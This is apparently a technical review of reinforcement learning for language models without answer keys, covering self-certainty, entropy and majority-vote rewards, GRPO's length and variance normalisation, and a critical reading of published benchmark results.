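$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[u_\theta(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[u_\theta(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, u_\theta(o)\big]$$

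The gradient of expected self-certainty has two parts. The first makes the model write high-scoring answers more often, and the second makes it more certain while it produces the same text. With a verified reward, the second part would be zero. GRPO omits it for self-certainty too, because it treats the score as a constant. Strictly speaking, Intuitor therefore doesn't follow this gradient, even before normalisation.

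The second part is better left out because it raises self-certainty equally in right and wrong answers, without comparing them. A language model computes its probabilities from one raw number per token, called a logit. The derivative of self-certainty at one position with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $p_t(v) - 1/|V|$. Gradient ascent therefore raises the logit of every token whose probability is above $1/|V|$, the value under a uniform distribution, and lowers the rest. Under GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so an increase in self-certainty shared equally by all the answers gives none of them an advantage. Only answers that score above the group's average become more probable.

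Both groups tested direct optimisation. When Zhao and colleagues minimised negative self-certainty as a loss, self-certainty rose quickly and accuracy rose for a while, but then the model collapsed. Intuitor stayed stable in the same comparison. The early gain suggests that greater certainty helps at first, even without any choice between answers.

Chen and colleagues, whose image method IRIS rewards low self-certainty, ran the opposite experiment by maximising negative self-certainty directly with gradient ascent. After hundreds of steps, Janus-Pro produced meaningless images. Because the sign of the derivative is reversed, each step moves the distribution towards uniform, and a uniform distribution over image tokens produces random patches. The objective still included the KL penalty, but at its usual weight the penalty did not prevent this.

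The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because other things changed too. GRPO normalises every group's rewards to a common scale, whereas the direct objective uses the raw score, so a penalty with the same $\beta$ constrains the two methods to different degrees. Chen and colleagues' formulas also sum negative self-certainty over an answer's tokens for GRPO but average it for the direct objective. A stronger penalty might have kept the direct version stable for longer.

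### Does GRPO regularise by itself?

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to "implicit regularization". They argue that fully random output would have the highest possible reward, but GRPO can only choose among outputs that the model produces, so it settles on the most uncertain images that are still sensible.

Choosing among samples limits how far the model moves in one round, but not where it ends up after many. Within a round, an output that is never sampled can't get a positive advantage, and a model that draws ordinary images won't draw static in eight attempts. But the next round samples from the updated model. If the most uncertain images in each round are slightly less coherent than the rest, rewarding them shifts the whole range of samples, and after several hundred rounds an image that would once have been extreme can be typical.

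Two runs by Chen and colleagues support this objection. In one, they used GRPO to minimise self-certainty on the image tokens only, leaving the text description out of the reward. The results were similar to the full method's at first but deteriorated rapidly after 200 steps. This run used the same image signal and algorithm as IRIS, so if the explanation were sufficient, sampling from the model should have kept the images sensible. In the other run, they maximised self-certainty on the image tokens, and quality dropped quickly. That result is weaker evidence against the explanation, since the model already draws some plain images.

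GRPO did not protect language models from similar rewards either. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on negative entropy, and after a few updates the model wrote the same character whatever the prompt. The base model already produced some repetitive answers, which the reward favoured because repetition has low entropy. GRPO did outperform direct optimisation in both comparisons, most plausibly because it slows exploitation of the reward. How long the delay lasts depends on the reward and on what the starting model writes.

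### How much the KL penalty matters

Zhao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training the 3B model on MATH with four values of $\beta$. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| KL weight | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 0 | 80.9 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 |
| 0.0001 | 79.3 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
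| 0.01 | 80.3 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 39.4 |

The weight of the penalty hardly affects the results in mathematics. The model improved about as much without a penalty as with the default one, so 58 updates on self-certainty were not enough to ruin its mathematical performance. In programming, however, LiveCodeBench accuracy was slightly below that of the untrained model when the penalty was absent or very small, and only the two larger weights improved it.

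Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy outside mathematics is highly sensitive to the penalty, and describe the penalty as a safeguard against degeneration. The claim of high sensitivity seems too strong for CRUXEval-O, where all four models scored far above the starting point. The default value was also the best of the four on both programming benchmarks, so the gains they report there come from the most favourable setting they tried. Each row is a single run, and the table does not show how long a run could continue without the penalty.

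### Dividing by length and by spread

GRPO's two divisions cause their own distortions, which researchers first analysed for verified rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with the factor $1/T_i$. If two correct answers each have an advantage of 1, every token gets a weight of 0.005 in a 200-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training favours the short one. If both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.005 and −0.001, so each token of the long answer is penalised less. Training therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

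Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using an answer key. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks. GRPO's formula may therefore cause part of the growth that other researchers had read as a sign of emerging reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found division by length in five widely used implementations of PPO, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it.

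Later papers disagree about how large the effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces it mainly to wrong answers, and reports that a model trained on right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than one trained on right answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that high accuracy shortens answers and low accuracy lengthens them, but that the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the net effect is small. The starting model also matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that training with the $1/T_i$ weight was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt varied greatly in length, but stable on a distilled reasoning model whose answers varied less.

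When self-certainty is the reward, training separates confident answers from unconfident ones instead of right answers from wrong ones. Among answers of above-average confidence, it reinforces the short ones more strongly per token, and among the others, it discourages the long ones less strongly. Zhao and colleagues' runs with verified rewards also divide by answer length, which makes the comparison between the two rewards fairer, but this division could still contribute to growth in length under either reward. Comparing results across papers is harder because some methods don't divide by length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists two other methods with intrinsic rewards, entropy minimisation and EMPO, among those that don't.

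Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If one of eight answers is right, that answer has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each right answer if four are right. Subtracting the mean alone would give 0.875 and 0.5, so the division triples the first advantage and doubles the second. Questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves therefore count for more, an effect that Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias.

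With a confidence reward, the division most increases the influence of questions whose answers barely differ in confidence. Without it, the second group in the worked example would have advantages of −0.005, −0.003, −0.001 and +0.009, and its influence would be a hundredth of the first group's. However, the size of an update would then depend on the scale of the score, so a learning rate suited to one confidence measure might not suit another. Zhao and colleagues vary the KL weight, the reward and the group size, but keep both divisions throughout.

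## Rewards from agreement among sampled answers

Ensemble-based rewards are higher for answers that agree with other answers to the same question. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, which can be compared for this purpose. In the selection experiments on MATH, voting selected the right answer more often than self-certainty did, which is a reason to expect agreement to work well as a training reward too.

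### A vote in place of the answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the simplest version. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because they train on the questions of the test itself, without the answers. For each question, the program samples $N$ responses, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, and takes the most frequent one as a label $\hat{y}$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{y}]$$

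Training is otherwise the same as with an answer key. Strictly speaking, the vote is by plurality, since the winning answer needs more votes than any other but not more than half.

Suppose eight responses end in 42, 42, 42, 36, 36, 40, 48 and 7. The label is 42, so three responses get a reward of 1 and five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484. The table gives the resulting advantages, along with those from EMPO, a softer reward explained below.

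| Final answer | Responses | Vote reward | Vote advantage | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0.375 | +1.15 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40, 48, 7 | 1 each | 0 | −0.77 | 0.125 | −1.15 |

If 42 is right, an answer key would give the same advantages as the vote. If 36 is right, training discourages the two correct responses and reinforces three wrong ones. If the right answer is 50, which no response gave, an answer key would produce no update, while the vote still reinforces 42.

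When all eight responses agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect, whether or not the shared answer is right. If all eight differ, Zuo and colleagues' published pseudo-code picks the first answer in the list and gives it an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. This is less likely when more responses are sampled for the vote. Zuo and colleagues use 64 responses to choose the label and 32 of them for the update.

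Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on the same benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 63.7% and from 4.6% to 10.0%. On MATH-500, the Qwen model did almost as well as a copy trained on the same test questions with their answers. Because the models trained on the test questions, these figures are not comparable with results from models trained on separate data. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

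Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, using 624 tokens on average. At the hardest level, accuracy rose by 16.8 points. The model's low initial score on the easiest problems was most likely due to a failure to state an answer and stop, since it did better on moderately hard ones.

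Although the labels come from the model's own votes, training can make the model more accurate than its initial vote, because the program takes a new vote in every round and the labels improve with the model. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single answers after training were on average more than 20 points more accurate than its initial vote. On AIME 2024 the margin looks much smaller. The 7B model's initial labels were right for 37% of the questions, and after training its single answers were right 40.2% of the time.

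### Why wrong labels do less damage than expected

The model improved on AIME even though 63% of the labels were wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong response still receives the correct reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong label. The untrained model's wrong answers varied widely, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, so 92% of the rewards were correct.

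That figure is less reassuring than it looks because all the incorrect rewards fall on the mislabelled questions, where every response with a reward of 1 is wrong. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies the error. If the most common answer makes up 16.6% of the group, each response that gives it gets an advantage of 2.24. Training still helped overall, perhaps because correct solutions to different problems share methods, while the rewarded wrong answers have little in common and their effects partly cancel out.

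The mechanism fails when wrong answers cluster. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the vote in each round, and proposes checking answers with outside tools. Multiple-choice questions make clustering likely, since a question with four options has only three wrong answers. This may be one reason why TTRL changed GPQA-Diamond scores by only −1.4 to +4.9 points across the six main models.

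### Credit for the runner-up

A vote discards everything about the answers except which one won, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), the method of Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, keeps more of this information. The program sorts the $G$ responses into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each response with its cluster's share of the group:

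$$r_i = \frac{|c(o_i)|}{G}$$

In the worked example, the responses ending in 36 now have an advantage of 0 instead of −0.77, so if 36 is right, training no longer discourages it. If all eight answers differ, all the advantages are zero, so training doesn't favor an arbitrary answer.

EMPO's name refers to semantic entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of answers in cluster $j$. It is 1.49 for the group in the worked example and 2.08 for eight different answers. The average reward in a group equals the sum of the squared shares, which generally grows as the answers concentrate in fewer clusters, so raising the reward tends to lower the entropy. EMPO also trains only on questions where $H$ lies between two thresholds. The most common answer is too unreliable when $H$ is above the upper threshold, and further training risks overconfidence when $H$ is below the lower one.

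On five mathematics benchmarks, EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with an answer key. EMPO's lead over GRPO comes entirely from AMC23, where it solved three more of the 40 problems.

EMPO can also handle free-text answers, but it then needs a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to check whether two answers mean the same thing. That model doesn't check correctness, but it makes the reward depend partly on something outside the model being trained. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.1% to 50.1% with EMPO, compared with 54.5% when trained with reference answers. Before this training, the model scored 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples, so better prompting could have produced most of the improvement.

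### Steps that lean towards the answer

Voting and EMPO both ignore how a response reached its answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, use the intermediate steps as well. Their method, CoVo, divides a response into $T$ steps and measures, before each one, how far the model is from a given final answer $y$:

$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j})$$

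Here $s_i$ is the question followed by the first $i$ steps. The distance is small if the model would readily give $y$ at that point. The program computes it for every distinct answer in the group. Consistency, $\mathrm{Con}$, is the fraction of points at which the response's own answer is the nearest. Volatility, $\mathrm{Vol}$, is the position of the last point at which another answer was nearer, divided by $T$. If a response has five points, numbered 0 to 4, and a rival answer is nearer at points 0 and 2, its consistency is 0.6 and its volatility 0.4. All $n$ responses with the same final answer share one reward:

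$$r = \frac{1}{n}\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Con}_i \,(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i) \right\|$$

The formula is meant to favour high consistency and low volatility, but volatility has little effect on it. For a single response, the vector has length $\mathrm{Con}$ regardless of volatility. Volatility affects the reward only when it differs between responses with the same answer. Because it is always below 1 radian, it can lower the reward by at most about 12%, so the reward is close to average consistency. The reward does not depend on the number of votes, so an answer that appears once can receive a higher reward than the most common answer.

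CoVo adds a curiosity bonus for steps to which the model assigns low probability. Training on the bonus alone made both tested models worse than they were before training, and leaving it out changed MATH-500 accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared the rewards on MATH-500. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | EMPO | CoVo | Answer key (GRPO) |
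|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.2 |

The trained versions of each model differ by at most 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500. These results support agreement rewards in general but give no reason to prefer CoVo to a simple vote, which takes much less compute. The better argument for CoVo is that, over longer training, a model rewarded by a simple vote could learn to answer 0 to every question, since it would then win every vote.

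### Two wordings of one question

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, require agreement between two versions of a question. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each training question. The program samples eight responses to each version, finds the most frequent answer on each side, and uses it to score the other side:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{y}'], \qquad r'_i = \mathbf{1}[a'_i = \hat{y}]$$

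The primed symbols belong to the rephrased question. If 36 is the most common answer to that question, the two original responses ending in 36 now have an advantage of +1.73, and the three ending in 42 have −0.58. Responses are no longer rewarded for an error caused only by the original wording, but they can still be rewarded for one that the model makes under both wordings.

A second version keeps the original question and takes the vote from a slowly changing copy of the model. At each step, the copy's weights move between 0.01% and 1% of the way towards those of the model in training, so a sudden change in the model doesn't immediately change the labels it learns from.

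After training on MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 46.8% on MATH500 with ordinary voting, 50.2% with voting across rephrasings and 47.0% with the answer key. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 79.8%, 81.2% and 82.6%, respectively. Rephrasing also doubles the number of training questions, so a fairer comparison is with ordinary voting on the original and rephrased questions together, which scored 48.0% for Llama and 80.2% for Qwen. On GSM8K, the extra questions alone raised the Qwen model's score from 89.8% to 93.5%, and exchanging the labels added only 0.2 points.

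The answer key had a clearer advantage on DAPO-14k, a larger training set of about 14,100 questions. After training on this set, the Qwen model scored 86.6% on MATH500 with the key, 80.6% with the slowly changing copy, 78.6% with ordinary voting and 78.4% with rephrasing.

### Votes against confidence scores

Zhao and colleagues included a plurality vote in their own experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with three rewards and identical settings, with these accuracies in percent:

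| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Plurality vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training with voting as the reward worked as well as training with the answer key, and self-certainty was slightly behind, by 12 questions on MATH500. Self-certainty was clearly ahead on both programming benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this lead to self-certainty rewarding the whole response instead of only the final result.

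The *Co-rewarding* experiments only partly agree. In the paper's main comparison, voting beat self-certainty on LiveCodeBench for all three models trained on MATH, for example by 30.5% to 27.2% with Qwen3-8B-Base. Voting also led on MATH500 for two of the three, by 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 3.4 for Llama. However, these runs used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the rate at which Zhao and colleagues saw self-certainty training decline on Qwen2.5-7B, which may have put self-certainty at a disadvantage. Together, the two papers' results slightly favour voting in mathematics but do not settle which method is better in programming.

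The vote depends only on the final answers, so a model can't raise its reward by using more formulas. But this also means that a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution.

### Where there is nothing to count

Two essays or programs almost never match word for word, so a vote needs another way to tell whether they agree. Grouping essays by meaning requires deciding which differences matter. Comparing programs by their outputs requires suitable test inputs and somewhere to run the code. Images are also hard to match, because two images can both fit a prompt and have hardly any image tokens in common. *TTRV* (2025) bases rewards on answer frequencies for models that process images, but those models answer questions about images in words and don't generate images.

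Reliable votes also take many samples. Zuo and colleagues ran 80 episodes on AIME 2024, which comes to 5,120 responses per question if an episode is one pass through the questions. *SelectTTRL* (2026) reduces the computation by choosing which questions to train on and leaves the voting procedure unchanged. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, seven responses per question were enough for the plurality vote, but they trained on 7,500 problems, so no single label mattered much.

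All these methods still need questions, which some systems also generate. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes how the model in R-Zero writes both the problems and the answers it trains on.

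## What confidence rewards achieve in mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor, which trains a model on its own self-certainty, performs as well in mathematics as training with an answer key, and better in programming. Two other papers from 2025 report similar gains from rewarding low entropy. Researchers have also run this kind of training for longer, tried it on other models, and compared it with deliberately useless rewards. Accuracy often rises at first, especially with Qwen models, but part of the rise has causes other than better reasoning. For instance, the model may learn to put its final answer where the grading program searches for it.

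### Intuitor against an answer key

The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-3B, trained for 58 updates on the MATH problems with either self-certainty or the answer key as the reward. Zhao and colleagues then extended the comparison to other models. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent before training, after training with the answer key, and after training with self-certainty. They did not train Qwen3-14B with the answer key.

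| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 74.7 / 71.1 | 9.0 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 5.6 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 32.8 / 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 / 82.6 / 79.2 | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 / 82.9 / 87.3 | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 / 91.7 / 92.3 | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0 |
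| Qwen3-14B | 48.0 / – / 86.4 | 79.4 / – / 83.4 | 35.8 / – / 35.6 | 66.3 / – / 67.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.8 / 71.4 / 72.3 | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6 | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 69.1 / 71.0 / 71.0 | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5 |

The claim that self-certainty matches the answer key is generous for the 3B model. Training with self-certainty raised its scores by 11.9 points on GSM8K and 6.8 on MATH500, about three quarters of the 15.3 and 9.2 points gained with the answer key. The MATH500 gap is small enough to be chance. The GSM8K gap is about 45 of 1,319 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance, and the 1.5B model shows similar gaps. The claim holds for the 7B and 14B models, where self-certainty equalled or beat the answer key on both benchmarks.

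With the original settings, training of the larger models collapsed almost immediately. Even before training, the 7B model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this more frequent. To keep self-certainty training stable, Zhao and colleagues simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled about twice as many answers per problem. They did not search for the best settings, so the 7B and 14B results are weak evidence about which reward is better when each has settings that suit it.

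Training with self-certainty also raised accuracy faster at first. After 10 updates, covering 1,280 problems, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% and 59.6% for the model trained with the answer key. Zhao and colleagues present this as rapid initial learning, but the final scores with self-certainty were 79.2% and 61.2%, so the remaining 48 updates improved neither score. Accuracy kept rising in the model trained with the answer key.

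Zhao and colleagues tried self-certainty as a warm-up before training with the answer key. One pass through MATH with self-certainty followed by one with the key brought the 3B model to 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the key. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards in a single run did not help (63.2%). The warm-up's lead is 14 questions in one pair of runs, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

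### From mathematics to programming

With the 3B model, the advantage of self-certainty is clearer in transfer to code. After training on mathematics alone, the model scored higher on both code benchmarks when it was rewarded for self-certainty than when it was rewarded for matching the answer key.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer to more structured reasoning, but their sample outputs suggest that some of it came from the model attempting problems it had previously left blank. The LiveCodeBench prompt ends with an empty template, in which a comment marks the place for the program. On one problem, the untrained model returned the template unchanged. It still did so after 10 and 20 updates with self-certainty, then wrote a wrong program at 30 and a correct one at 40. The model trained with the answer key returned the empty template on another problem and refused to answer a third.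 If this was common, which a few chosen examples can't show, part of the gap on LiveCodeBench reflects how often each model attempted the task.

The results of training on code also suggest that self-certainty did not teach the model to program. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model with this reward on 3,200 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. It scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench and 41.1% on CRUXEval-O, almost the same as after training on mathematics. If the reward had taught the model to program, training on programming problems should have raised these scores more than training on mathematics did.

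Self-certainty's advantage on LiveCodeBench also disappears in larger models. Training with the answer key scored one point higher at 7B, and the two methods were level at 14B. On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty still led by 3.6 points at 7B and 4.0 at 14B, and a real improvement is more plausible here. The benchmark requires reasoning and answer together in a fixed format, and the models trained with self-certainty often worked through the program in ordinary prose before filling in that format. However, training with the answer key scored higher on this benchmark with the 1.5B model. The gains also don't extend to general knowledge, at least for the 3B model, whose MMLU-Pro score rose from 37.7% to 37.9% with self-certainty and to 40.3% with the answer key.

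Outside the Qwen family, models gained less from both rewards. On MATH500, OLMo-2 rose by 7.0 points with self-certainty and 7.2 with the answer key, while Llama-3.2 rose by 4.0 and 5.8. OLMo-2's developers published its training data, so anyone can search it for test questions, which makes its result somewhat more credible. Intuitor failed on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy stayed near zero. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training on the chat format. GRPO has nothing useful to reinforce when a model almost never writes an orderly answer.

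### Rewarding low entropy

Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, RENT, rewards low average token entropy. They tested it on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, training a separate copy of each model for each benchmark. They also tested a reward of 1 for any answer in the required format, right or wrong, a comparison that the Intuitor paper lacks. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent, with AIME questions from 2024.

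| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

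RENT gained 7.5 points on average. Rewarding only the format gained about 2.5 points, as did rewarding answers at random, so about a third of RENT's gain did not require a measure of confidence. The other two thirds are the best evidence that a confidence reward can do more than improve the format of answers. RENT's lead over voting comes entirely from AIME, where it amounts to three questions out of 30. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods' averages are almost equal.

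The format matters more for some of the other models. GPQA offers four choices, so guessing should score 25%, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct started at 22.5%, probably because the grader couldn't find some of its answers. The format reward raised its score to 34.0%, and RENT raised it to 40.0%.

RENT trained these models on the test questions of every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, five of the six models gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Some had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had more and still rose only from 74.5% to 74.8%. The sixth model, Mistral-7B, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%. Its gain was not just from better formatting, since the format reward raised it only to 39.3%.

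Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used separate questions for training and testing in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a model already fine-tuned for such tasks, on 25,000 programming prompts. One version of their method lowers entropy directly by gradient descent on a single response per prompt. Two others use reinforcement learning with four responses per prompt; one rewards low token entropy and the other rewards high log-probability of the whole response. For comparison, they also trained on verified answers with GRPO and with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group.

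| Training | MATH-500 | Average of five mathematics benchmarks | Average of two coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Verified reward, GRPO | 71.8 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Verified reward, RLOO | 73.0 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Direct entropy minimisation | 67.2 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reward for low token entropy | 70.8 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Reward for high log-probability | 67.2 | 41.6 | 26.4 |

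The low-entropy reward falls between the two verified methods in both mathematics and code, so "comparable" is a fair description. Directly minimising entropy did nearly as well in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but gained almost nothing in code. Agarwal and colleagues stopped each reinforcement-learning run early, according to performance on a validation set. If they measured performance by accuracy, as is usual, that set needed answers, which weakens the claim that the method needs no labels.

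The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With the same data, RLOO raised its average on the five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to 25.6%, while the three entropy methods reached between 19.9% and 20.5%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviors that Qwen models already have, which makes its confidence unreliable. Lowering the model's entropy during generation, without changing its weights, helped more than training did with the entropy methods. Sharpening its token probabilities raised the average to 21.7%, and a simpler version that lowers the sampling temperature raised it to 23.1%.

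Another task, outside mathematics and code, was to predict from a person's stated values how that person would see a new situation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after it. The gain may be small because a model can be confident about people in general while knowing little about a particular person.

### Past the first twenty updates

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) closely repeated the Intuitor set-up, but with eight answers per question instead of seven. It tested three confidence rewards and measured accuracy every 20 updates. The table shows MATH500 accuracy in percent for two of the rewards.

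| Model | Reward | Start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Low token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
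| Qwen3-4B | Low token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Low token entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

In *No Free Lunch*, Qwen2.5-3B improved for 20 updates, lost the gain by 40 and ended seven points below its starting score. This conflicts sharply with the Intuitor paper, in which Zhao and colleagues stopped at almost the same point, after 58 updates, with a score of 61.2%. Two differences may explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues used a system prompt that instructed the model to stop as soon as it had given its answer, and *No Free Lunch* omits that instruction. They also let the learning rate fall towards zero during training, which limits the damage late updates can do. If details this small decide whether accuracy rises or falls, the method is fragile. Zhao and colleagues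 partly concede this when they call self-certainty a weaker signal than correct answers.

The results also do not support a general preference for self-certainty over entropy. Rewarding low entropy worked far better on both Qwen3 models, but on Qwen2.5-3B it gained less than two points and then collapsed.

The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start under all three rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe this as little improvement, but the model fell 14 points under self-certainty. To find out why, they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, then trained the blends with self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved, but the blend with 20% did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to entropy, which was 0.81 in the base model and 0.38 in the instruction-tuned one. They conclude that a model can benefit only if it starts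 with enough uncertainty for training to reduce. However, the blends probably also differed in how well they followed the required format, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

RENT improved instruction-tuned models, which seems to contradict this, but it trained on the test questions. In the one case where it did not, most of its models' scores barely changed.

### Right answers in the wrong format

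A grading program for MATH500 usually looks for the final answer inside a box, which the model draws with a typesetting command. A correct solution without the box can score zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers by both correctness and format as self-certainty training went on:

| Updates | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
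| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Measured accuracy rose because 28 more answers earned credit, but the number of right answers fell by two. The whole improvement at 20 updates was therefore in format. By 40 updates the model had lost 30 right answers, and the better format hid the loss, so that its score was back where it began. (The paper prints the last row's totals for right and wrong answers the wrong way round, and so reports an even steeper fall, to 235.)

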